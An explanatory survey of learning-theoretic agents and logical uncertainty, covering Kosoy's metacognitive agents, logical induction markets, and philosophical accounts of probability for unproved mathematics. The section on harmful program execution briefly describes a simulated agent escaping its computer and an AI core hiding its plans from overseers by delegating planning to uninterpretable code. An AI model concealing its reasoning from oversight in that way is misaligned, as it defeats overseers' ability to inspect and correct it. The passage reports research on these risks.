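Kosoy's standard requires the agent to do as well as its joint hypothesis about programs and the world allows, given that it has to find out about the programs by running them. She compared this kind of standard with two simpler ones. The first would require the agent to do only as well as its hypothesis guarantees when nothing is known about any program. H1 then guarantees nothing about the lamp, so an agent that pays $48 every day passes. This is too weak, because an agent can guarantee itself more by using its computer. The second would compare the agent with one that knows the output of every program. The agent would then have to bet correctly as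 soon as it had learned H1, without time to find P2. Kosoy considers this infeasible in general, since it leads back to agents like AIXI.

She suggested that researchers could plausibly make the separate counting of samples rigorous, but did not prove that any agent achieves it. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was "still pending".

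### The quoted prior

In the lamp example, the agent has ordinary hypotheses about the world that mention programs. Kosoy also proposes a more radical arrangement, in which the agent puts all its beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent starts with a program that samples possible worlds from some prior. All of its uncertainty is then about what programs output, including those the sampling program relies on.

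Suppose an agent has to get a $100 robot to the far side of a frozen lake. Driving around the lake costs $30 in fuel. Driving across costs nothing if the ice holds, but if it breaks, the robot is lost. The agent has four programs, W1 to W4, that simulate the ice under different assumptions, and each outputs either "holds" or "breaks". The prior gives each a probability of 1/4. The sampling program picks one of the four at random and returns its output.

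The computational universes in this example are the 16 possible combinations of outputs from the four simulations. Each one determines a probability that the ice breaks. For example, if only W4 outputs "breaks", the probability is 1/4. An agent that has run none of the simulations has to allow for every probability from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens as the agent runs them one at a time and each outputs "holds".

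| Simulations run | Highest probability that the ice breaks | Worst expected loss from driving across |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 0.75 | $75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | $25 |
| 4 | 0 | $0 |

The agent drives around the lake if it has to decide after two simulations, and across it after three. A Bayesian with the same prior and unlimited computing power would know all four outputs from the start. It would drive across the lake regardless of the fourth output, because the expected loss would be at most $25. The agent makes the same choice after three simulations, so it doesn't need to run the fourth.

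Kosoy's example of a quoted prior is the Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses to weigh every world that a program can generate. No computer can sample it exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. A computational universe removes this obstacle because it is a complete table of program outputs. The sampling program can look up the outputs it needs in any computational universe γ, whether or not γ is correct. For each γ, this gives a probability distribution κ(γ) over worlds. The agent combines κ with its belief Θ about programs to form its overall belief, written Θ ⋉ κ. Murphy chooses a distribution over computational universes from Θ, and κ then fixes the probabilities of the worlds, leaving Murphy no further choice.

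An agent can also quote beliefs about mathematics. Suppose a program B reads the text of other programs and outputs a belief about what they return. The hypothesis "the belief that B outputs is true" can be short even if that belief covers millions of programs. If the agent learns this hypothesis by checking a sample of those programs, it can consult B about the rest, and so use what it has learned to improve how it learns. The hypothesis can become circular, because B's belief may cover B itself. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one probability distribution over computational universes is always consistent with such a hypothesis.

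### Worlds with permanent mistakes

Learning theorists call an irreversible change for the worse a trap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a minimal example with two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good outcome and action B permanently to a bad one. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and gets only one try, so no learning method can guarantee low regret in both.

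A Bayesian agent can still choose the plan with the best expected result under its prior. However, when the world may contain traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve thousands of other search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This is true even with only a few hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

The quoted prior lets the agent experiment on programs. The agent can run W1 as often as it likes, whereas a robot that tests the ice may sink. Kosoy argues that if the agent survives long enough, it can learn most facts about programs. As it learns them, its behaviour in the outside world comes closer to that of a Bayesian who had all the outputs from the start.

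If all four simulations leave out a warm current, the agent will still drive across the lake and lose the robot, as the Bayesian would. The agent also needs enough time to think before it acts. A simulation that takes a day is useless if a storm will destroy the robot in an hour.

The agent also can't avoid the NP-hardness by simulating every plan. With fifty steps and two options at each step, there are about 10^15 plans, which is too many to simulate. Kosoy has sketched an approach for cases where a computer can quickly calculate what the prior predicts after any given history. The agent treats each prediction as the output of a program and looks for patterns across the predictions, which might include a simple rule for recognising actions that do no long-term damage.

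The agent then has to learn both the pattern and how to act well in the real world given that pattern. It learns the pattern by querying its own predictions, where a bad guess uses only computing time. Learning to act well involves the usual balance between trying new things and using what already works. In the simplest version, the agent finishes learning the pattern before it starts learning to act. More realistically, it does both at once and looks only for patterns in futures that are still possible. Kosoy describes the resulting guarantee as opportunistic, since the agent benefits whenever its current beliefs contain a useful pattern that it can learn. The sketch gives no guarantee if they never contain one.

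### What the hypotheses cannot include

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the setting as inherently nonrealizable, because the full truth includes the output of every program. No algorithm can compute all of these outputs, even with unlimited time, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of lambda terms whether they are equivalent. Any hypothesis the agent can compute with therefore describes only part of the truth.

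The outside world is less of a problem, at least in principle. "The world behaves according to program W" is a simple hypothesis if W is short, even if W would take a billion years to run. Kosoy adds that "the world is a sample from the Solomonoff prior" is also simple, although that prior is uncomputable.

A conventional learner with limited computing power has to leave W out of its prior, because it could never calculate W's predictions. A metacognitive agent can include W without knowing most of W's outputs, so the knowledge missing from its hypotheses is mathematical.

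### When running a program does harm

All of this assumes that the agent can run programs without serious consequences, which Kosoy calls an approximation. She thinks it reasonable to treat most programs as having no irreversible harmful side effects, but doesn't expect this to hold for all of them. For example, a program might exploit a flaw in the hardware it runs on and affect the world directly, rather than through the agent's actions.

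A program might also simulate another agent with goals of its own. Kosoy warns that the simulated agent might escape from the computer, a danger she calls a non-Cartesian daemon. If the metacognitive agent is certain that running programs never has side effects, it has no reason to avoid such a simulation. "Cartesian" refers to the assumed boundary between an agent and its environment, which the simulated agent would cross.

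Kosoy has also used the design to model how an AI system might hide its plans from overseers who can read some of its thoughts. The overseers would catch the core if it openly considered something harmful. The core might instead learn to think only that it should run a certain program for some abstract reason, while uninterpretable code in the envelope does the planning. The core would also have learned to improve that code, possibly making it even harder to interpret.

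Kosoy suggests that the agent could somewhat randomise the exact code it runs each time, as a partial remedy for side effects. She thinks this might be related to quantilization, a technique in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one. Randomising should help most when the harm depends on an exact sequence of instructions, as a hardware exploit often does. It would probably help less against a simulated agent, which could behave similarly under many versions of the code. Designers could also give the agent a prior that accounts for side effects, though Kosoy notes that this might make it less efficient.

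## Logical induction: prices set by a market of betting programs

A metacognitive agent learns about programs by running them, and it can leave the probability of an output open. Logical induction instead assigns a single probability to every mathematical statement, including those that nobody has proved or refuted, and revises these probabilities each day as new theorems arrive. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat the probabilities as market prices and consider them reasonable if no fast betting program can keep making money from them.

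This is a weaker form of an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for logical uncertainty. Suppose a bookmaker has worked out that a program prints 7, and a bettor who has not gives each digit probability 1/10. The bookmaker can sell the bettor a bet on 6, which is certain to lose. Only a logically omniscient bettor is safe from every such bookmaker. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 therefore called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and his co-authors provide one by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time.

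### Theorems, prices and plausible worlds

The market needs a formal language and a source of theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs output. The source of theorems, called a deductive process, is a program that publishes a finite list of statements each day and never withdraws any. In this example, the list for day n, written D_n, contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, so theorems with long proofs appear late.

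On day n, the market sets a price p_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each statement φ (phi). This price is also the market's probability that φ is true. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If p_n(φ) is 0.3, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for 30 cents that day. A trader that sells a share it doesn't own owes $1 if φ is true.

Many shares remain unsettled for a long time, and some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. To value these shares, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds, each of which assigns "true" or "false" to every statement. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. For example, if programs P and Q both output yes, but the deductive process has published only that their outputs agree, a world in which both output no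 is still plausible. Such worlds resemble the counterpossibles in Γ, and the deductive process rules them out as it publishes more theorems.

A trader's plausible net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares in some plausible world. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in another statement, ψ (psi), at 30 cents, spending $5 in total. In a world where both statements are false, its net worth is −$5. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the statements is true in every plausible world. The shares are now worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ.

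### The criterion

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. Such a trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

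For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the statement, the trader may be down 50 cents for each share. After that, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so the market fails the criterion.

Trading strategies must also be continuous, so that a small change in prices causes only a small change in the number of shares traded. Without this rule, there might be no suitable price for statements about the market itself. Let χ (chi) be the statement "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents", which logicians can construct with a standard technique for self-reference. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a trader profits by buying. Otherwise, χ is false and a trader profits by selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to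 selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between.

### A trader that buys "this digit is 7" for 5 cents

Suppose the statement for day n is that a certain digit of π is 7, and the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. The statements are quick to write down, but the function grows so fast that they are extremely slow to check. Suppose also that one in ten is true and that the market prices each new one at 0.05.

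A share costs 5 cents and pays $1 one time in ten, so the average gain per share is

0.10 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.05.

Out of 100 shares, ten gain 95 cents each, for a total of $9.50. The other 90 lose 5 cents each, or $4.50 in all, which leaves a profit of $5.

A trader that bought a share every day might still fail to exploit the market. The deductive process settles the statements so slowly that the trader would accumulate unsettled shares, and in some plausible world all of them are worthless. With 1,000 unsettled shares, the trader would lose $50 on them in that world, and this possible loss would keep growing.

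The trader can avoid this by buying one share at a time and waiting until the deductive process has settled the statement before buying another. The table shows its net worth just after it buys another share, if exactly one in ten of the settled shares has paid out.

| Shares settled | Spent on settled shares | Received | Net worth if the open share is worthless | Net worth if the open share pays |
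|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.50 | $1 | $0.45 | $1.45 |
| 100 | $5 | $10 | $4.95 | $5.95 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $100 | $49.95 | $50.95 |

The trader may lose money at first, such as $2 if the first 40 shares are worthless. But since one in ten shares pays in the long run, its losses eventually stop growing and its gains have no limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot price these statements at 5 cents on infinitely many days. It can't keep pricing them at 15 cents either, because a trader that sold shares at that price would also gain 5 cents per share on average. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 10 cents, so the price must converge to 10 cents.

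To make the strategy continuous, the trader can buy a full share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and a fraction of a share at prices in between, such as half a share at 7 cents. The trader must also be efficient, so it spends only a limited time each day checking whether its open share has settled. It may detect a settlement long after it happens, but this only delays the next purchase.

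The argument fails if sevens are rarer on the days when this trader buys. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with their definition of a pseudorandom sequence. A sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency 0.10 if one in ten is true in the long run in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make. The rule may use the market's prices and may count some days only partially. They prove that the price of the nth statement on day n converges to the frequency for every such sequence of decidable statements that a program can generate efficiently. Applying this to π requires assuming that its digits at these positions are pseudorandom in this sense.

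The trader may have to wait longer than the age of the universe between purchases. The criterion has no deadline, so the trader still counts as exploiting the market. But a logical inductor may keep the wrong price for a similarly long time.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Every efficient trader appears in this list, so the algorithm never has to work out whether a given program is efficient. The kth trader in the list starts trading on day k, so on day n the algorithm runs only the first n programs, each for the number of steps its limit allows. If a program returns a valid trading strategy in time, the algorithm uses that strategy. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day.

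The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and its net worth in some plausible world is −$0.60, so it has 40 cents left in that world. If its next trade could lose 80 cents there, the algorithm halves the trade. The algorithm checks every plausible world and applies the largest reduction that any of them requires. If the original trader has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world, its capped version stops trading.

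Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm includes one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A trader that exploits the market has a limit to its losses, so a copy with a budget above that limit makes exactly the same trades and also exploits the market.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Since that copy can lose at most b dollars, the combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. For example, the third trader's copy with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32. If this copy gains $3,200, it contributes $100, and the combined trader is at least $98 ahead even if all the other copies lose their whole budgets. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.

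The algorithm can calculate the sum even though it covers infinitely many budgets. On any given day, some budget is so large that no trader so far could have exceeded it. A trader's copies with larger budgets all behave identically, so the algorithm can add up their weights in one step.

The last step is to find prices from which the combined trader cannot profit. Its strategy for the day is a known continuous function of the prices. For each statement, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjusted price by adding to the price the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell. They raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. Suppose the combined trader deals in only one statement and buys (0.10 − x)/2 shares at price x. At a price of 0.05, it buys 0.025 shares, so the adjusted price is 0.075. At 0.10, it buys nothing, so the adjusted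 price equals the original.

With several statements, the prices are the coordinates of a point in a cube with one dimension per statement. The adjustment maps the cube continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each statement, the combined trader makes no trade, buys shares at $1 or sells them for $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

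The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out in full. The algorithm instead searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and therefore neither does any efficient trader.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

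The main argument for the criterion is that many desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from reasoning about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

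The price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price. The trader would earn at least 20 cents each cycle and never hold more than one share.

The limiting prices, written p_∞, are coherent, meaning they form an ordinary probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every refutable statement has a limiting price of 0. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. A logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient in the limit, unlike a real reasoner on any given day.

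Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) takes a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, a set that contains, for each statement, either that statement or its negation. It assigns probability 1 to the statements in the set and 0 to all others. These probabilities are coherent, and a program can approach them in the limit, but they are 0 or 1 even for statements that the original axioms neither prove nor disprove.

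If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement φ, a logical inductor never becomes certain about it, and its limiting price for φ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total. Since the deductive process never refutes φ, there would always be a plausible world in which each of those shares was worth $1.

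Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the axioms do not refute φ, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ (kappa) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every statement. This bound resembles the Solomonoff prior's preference for simple hypotheses. For a sequence of unknown bits about which the axioms have no information, the limiting prices do at least as well as the Solomonoff prior, up to a constant factor. A logical inductor can therefore also learn from ordinary observations if somebody adds them to the theorems it receives.

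### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A program could achieve some of these limits without learning anything. If it priced every statement at 0 and raised the price to 1 whenever a proof appeared, its limiting price would be 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything else. A logical inductor must also recognise patterns among theorems that the deductive process has not yet output.

Suppose a program can efficiently generate a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that p_n(φ_n) then converges to 1, however long the proofs are. They pair day n with φ_n only for convenience. The prices p_n(φ_{2n}) and p_n(φ_{n²}) also converge to 1, because those sequences of theorems can be generated efficiently too.

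Let φ_n be the statement that the slow primality test P1 and its faster replacement P2 agree on input n. If they always agree, each φ_n is a theorem, because running both programs on n proves it. The proof may be so long that it appears only well after day n, but for all large enough n, the market still prices φ_n close to 1 by day n. If the price of the current statement kept falling below 0.95, a trader could use the digit trader's strategy of buying one share at a time and gain at least 5 cents on each, since every share eventually pays.

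If Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement M, that P1 and P2 agree on all inputs, then the price of M converges to a limit below 1, even though the price of φ_n on day n converges to 1. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner's confidence in a true generalisation should approach certainty as it sees more examples. No algorithm can achieve this and also be coherent in the limit.

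Logical inductors also learn how statements are related before they can tell which ones are true. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. On day n, the market may be unable to predict the program's output on input n, but the prices of the three possible outputs must add up to nearly $1 for large n. If they kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and eventually receive $1, whichever output was correct. The theorem covers any linear relationship between the truth values of statements, as long as a program can efficiently list the cases.

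The result is more limited for programs that never halt. Suppose a program efficiently lists such programs, but the axioms cannot prove that any of them runs forever. The limiting price of "this program halts" then stays above 0 for each one. However, for any computable time limit f(n), the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the statements it considers 80 percent likely are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar property for logical inductors. Their result applies to an efficiently computable sequence of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove, when the day's statement is priced between 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true statements on those days converges, it converges to a value in that range. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps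 coming back arbitrarily close to the range. Days with prices near the edges of the range must be given less weight, so that the selection is continuous.

The second case can look like very poor calibration. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block repeats a single claim, that a particular remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of about one half. But each block is far larger than all the earlier ones combined, so by the end of a block of true statements, most of the statements that the reasoner considered 50 percent likely will have been true. A later block of false statements may reverse this.

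A forecaster can also be well calibrated but have bad judgement. It could be sure that some statements are true and still price them at 0.80 to balance out false ones at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also consider bias, the average difference between price and truth value, within any infinite selection of statements that an efficient rule can make using the prices. If the bias in a selection converges, it converges to 0. It always converges if the selected statements are far enough apart for a fast program to find out whether each one is true before the market prices the next.

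### Beliefs about its own prices

Peano arithmetic can express facts about programs, and a logical inductor is a program, so the market also prices statements about itself. Its estimates of its own current prices become accurate. If the price of φ_n on day n is 0.75, then for large n the market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that this price is between 0.70 and 0.80.

Prices also converge for the paradoxical statement χ. If the statement for each day n is that its own price that day is below 50 cents, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether they are above or below it.

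Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the difference between today's price and today's expectation of a later price tends to zero along any efficiently computable sequence of statements. For example, a price of 0.30 for "P outputs yes" is consistent with the market assigning equal probability to prices of 0.60 and 0 next week, since these average 0.30. If the market instead assigned probability 1 to a price of 0.60 next week, today's price should already be higher. The price and the expectation can still differ for a particular statement on a particular day.

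The market also trusts its future prices in a stronger sense. Roughly, conditional on its later price for φ being above 0.95, its current probability for φ is at least about 0.95, even if today's unconditional price is low. The precise theorem uses a threshold that fades in gradually, because a sharp cut-off would give the wrong result for paradoxical statements. For example, suppose φ asserts that its own price next week will be below 0.50. Conditional on that price being at least 0.50, φ is false, so its probability should be near 0 rather than at least 0.50.

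### Running time and speed of convergence

All these guarantees are asymptotic. Coherence holds for the limiting prices. The results about patterns, frequencies and the market's own beliefs hold with errors that shrink to zero as n grows, but no theorem gives a day by which the errors are small. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after arbitrary changes to its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict the prices for the first million days, and they could all be 0.

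There is no general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and any margin and calculate a deadline after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always stays within that margin of 1. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking prices after the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough margin, the price will be outside the margin at some time after the deadline. This procedure would decide whether any given statement is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

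The time needed to compute each day's prices is also unknown. The original paper gives no figure because the time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries fractions. The term "efficient" applies only to the traders. The market has to simulate all of them and then search for prices by brute force. To check one list of prices, it considers every way of assigning true or false to the statements the combined trader deals in. With 30 statements, that is about a billion assignments per list.

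Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but has inspired useful methods. The construction would still work if the market were restricted to traders that run in linear time. The market would then run faster but learn fewer patterns.

### Questions the market cannot be asked

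A logical inductor can't direct its computation the way a metacognitive agent can when it decides that running one particular program is worth the time. Someone who needs to know by tomorrow what a program P outputs can't make the market concentrate on statements about P. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-making program could use a logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related, and sometimes spend computing time running the market for longer. They describe this as purely speculative.

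The market also defines a conditional probability of φ given ψ on day n, which is p_n(φ and ψ) divided by p_n(ψ), capped at 1. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. This guarantee doesn't cover counterpossibles, such as what would follow if P output no when it actually outputs yes. Before the deductive process publishes P's output, the conditional probabilities may well be sensible, because the false output is still plausible. But the price of "P outputs no" converges to 0, and no theorem ensures that the conditional probabilities are reasonable along the way. An infra-Bayesian physicalist has to ask such questions about its own code whenever it compares two actions.

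### Later uses

*Logical Induction* proposed a practical approximation that would cover a narrow subject, use a small set of very fast traders, and find nearly stable prices with standard numerical methods. It left open whether this would work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which cites *Logical Induction*, proposes a bounded version of the Dutch book test as a training objective for language models.

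*Math for AI safety* (2026) brings up logical induction when discussing programs that reason about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. If a version with limited computing time runs out of time before finding a proof, it treats a statement it almost proved the same as one for which it has no evidence. A logical inductor would give each of these statements its own price while the search for a proof continued.

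## Other ways to assign probabilities to unproved mathematics

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π can follow Bayesian decision theory to the letter only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the bet is worth. He asked whether the theory could allow for that cost. Some philosophers responded by weakening the coherence requirements for limited reasoners. Other researchers either kept the laws of probability but gave up on computing the resulting probabilities, or looked for estimates that no fast program could improve.

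### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

Ian Hacking's answer, also from 1967, starts from the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money in every possibility, so the argument's force depends on which possibilities count. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops a modern version. A world is personally possible for someone who has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A person's probabilities are irrational only if the person would accept bets that together lose money in every personally possible world. By a theorem of de Finetti, the probabilities that avoid this are exactly the weighted averages of the truth values in those worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

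Suppose someone considers three statements, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". If they haven't noticed the connection, all eight combinations of truth values are personally possible. The table shows which probabilities they may then give C if they give A 0.3 and B 0.4.

| What the person has worked out | Worlds left | Permitted probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
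| C is "A or B", and A and B exclude each other | 3 | 0.7 |

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that such a rule is empty, because any statement could be uncertain for somebody. Pettigrew replies that the rule still binds each person. Somebody who has checked a formula with a truth table has ruled out every world in which it is false, so they ought to be certain of it, and they can break the rule by not being certain.

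The rule is much weaker for reasoning that nobody has done. A person who hasn't calculated a digit of π may give "this digit is 7" any probability. This also limits the answer to Savage. Pettigrew uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good on the value of information to decide when people should have thought harder. Suppose a person must either bet on whether a program outputs yes, losing $100 if wrong, or pay $48 to stay out. If they consider both outputs equally likely, running the program first saves them $48, so they should run it if that costs less than $48. If they are 99 percent sure of yes, which the theory allows, running it saves them only $1 in expectation.

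Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to explain how a theorem can support a scientific theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. The shift already had a probability of 1, so conditioning on it could not make Einstein's equations more probable. Garber answered that Einstein learned that the equations entail the shift. If that statement has its own probability, a Bayesian can condition on it.

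For example, a physicist might start with these weights:

| | Equations true | Equations false |
|---|---|---|
| They entail the shift | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| They do not entail the shift | 0.1 | 0.4 |

After the physicist derives the shift, only the first row remains, and the probability of the equations rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. With other starting weights, it could have fallen. Garber's method also needs a separate statement for each entailment, and the physicist has to know what that statement means. Pettigrew therefore adds a second kind of learning, in which a person rules out worlds directly, without learning any statement they had already considered.

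Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that coherence should be local, so that a reasoner with limited resources has to respect only the logical relationships within the small collection of statements and proofs it is working with.

### Living with incoherence

A simpler response is that Bayesian theory needs no repair, because the output of a program the reasoner hasn't run is an unknown like tomorrow's weather. A bookmaker who has run the program has inside information, and losing money to such a bookmaker isn't irrational. This response works well for a single program, but the probabilities of many related statements have to be coherent, and even checking whether they are is NP-hard. A Bayesian with limited computing power may therefore accept subtle Dutch books even if it can avoid the obvious ones.

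In 1977, Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that change as a person thinks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites him in arguing that estimates made with bounded resources cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following them takes computation. It notes that later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality, such as Halpern and Pass's in 2011, still use probability to model the outputs of unfinished computations.

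Measuring incoherence is useful if some of it is unavoidable. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose this as a guide for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They start from de Finetti's prevision game, in which a person names a fair price for a quantity and an opponent decides how much to buy or sell at that price. De Finetti asked only whether the opponent could guarantee a profit, while a rate of incoherence compares the guaranteed profit with the size of the bets.

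Suppose a program prints 7, and a person sets a price of 10 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if it does. An opponent who buys the ticket is certain to gain 90 cents. The rate of incoherence is this gain divided by the $1 payout, or 0.9. If the person does part of the calculation and raises the price to 60 cents, the rate falls to 0.4. The rate therefore reflects partial progress, while a simple test of coherence would only classify both prices as incoherent. But the person can't calculate the rate without knowing what the program prints, so it is more useful for judging a reasoner from outside than for choosing a price.

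Seidenfeld and colleagues list two older strategies. One is to let a person assign probabilities to A and to B without assigning one to every combination of them. The other is Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part of it. The stooge might report only that the question concerns some remote digit of π, and the statistician could then reasonably give each possible value a probability of 1/10. This breaks the rule that a reasoner should use all available evidence, since the statistician could have learned which digit of π the question concerned.

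Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that formal accounts often miss the central problem. A chess player may know where every piece can move and still need someone to point out a checkmate, because they haven't put that information together. He thinks explaining this failure requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information, which a list of permitted probabilities doesn't provide.

### Distributions over complete theories

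Another approach keeps all the laws of probability. In the 1960s, Gaifman showed how to define a probability distribution over the interpretations of a logical language. In effect, this is a distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every statement. A statement's probability is the total probability of the theories that contain it. These probabilities are coherent because each theory obeys the rules of logic.

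In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and his co-authors define a probability on sentences as a function that gives every logically valid sentence probability 1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. They prove that for some of these functions, the probability of a true general law approaches 1 as examples accumulate. A logical inductor can't do this for laws that its axioms don't prove.

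Abram Demski described a way to generate such theories in 2012. A program draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences it has already kept. If it continues forever, it builds a complete theory. Every sentence consistent with the axioms has some chance of being drawn early, so its probability is above zero.

The difficulty is checking consistency. Suppose a program P runs for a billion years and then outputs yes. If Demski's procedure draws the sentence "P outputs no", it has to reject that sentence, but it may need a billion years to find the contradiction. Other sentences are consistent, but no general method can confirm that they are.

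No program can calculate coherent probabilities for all statements of arithmetic to any desired accuracy while giving the axioms probability 1. If a program C could, someone could write a program D that has access to its own text and uses C to estimate the probability of "D outputs 1" to within 0.1. D would output 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so its output would contradict C's estimate.

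- If the estimate is above 0.5, D outputs 0. Arithmetic can prove this by following D's steps, so the probability of "D outputs 1" is 0 and the estimate should have been at most 0.1.
- If the estimate is 0.5 or less, D outputs 1. The probability is then 1, and the estimate should have been at least 0.9.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so C cannot exist. A program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches Demski's probabilities, but it cannot determine how close any guess is.

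Even if somebody could compute these distributions, they would not have helped Savage, because they assign probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π. They leave uncertainty only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

### What a computable reasoner can be asked to do

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Josiah Lopez-Wild asks which Bayesian rules a computer could follow if it had unlimited time and memory. His standard falls between those of two other philosophers. Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal reasoners because standards that depend on an agent's limits seem to rest on convention. David Thorstad defends bounded standards and argues that the relevant limits are fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture. Lopez-Wild's standard applies equally to every agent that can compute no more than a Turing machine can. Under it, if no such agent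 can satisfy a rule, real agents have no obligation to satisfy it.

Lopez-Wild's main result is that, on a wide class of spaces, no computable probability measure is only finitely additive. An example of an only finitely additive measure is the fair lottery over all whole numbers that de Finetti allowed. Each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win, even though infinitely many zeros don't add up to 1.

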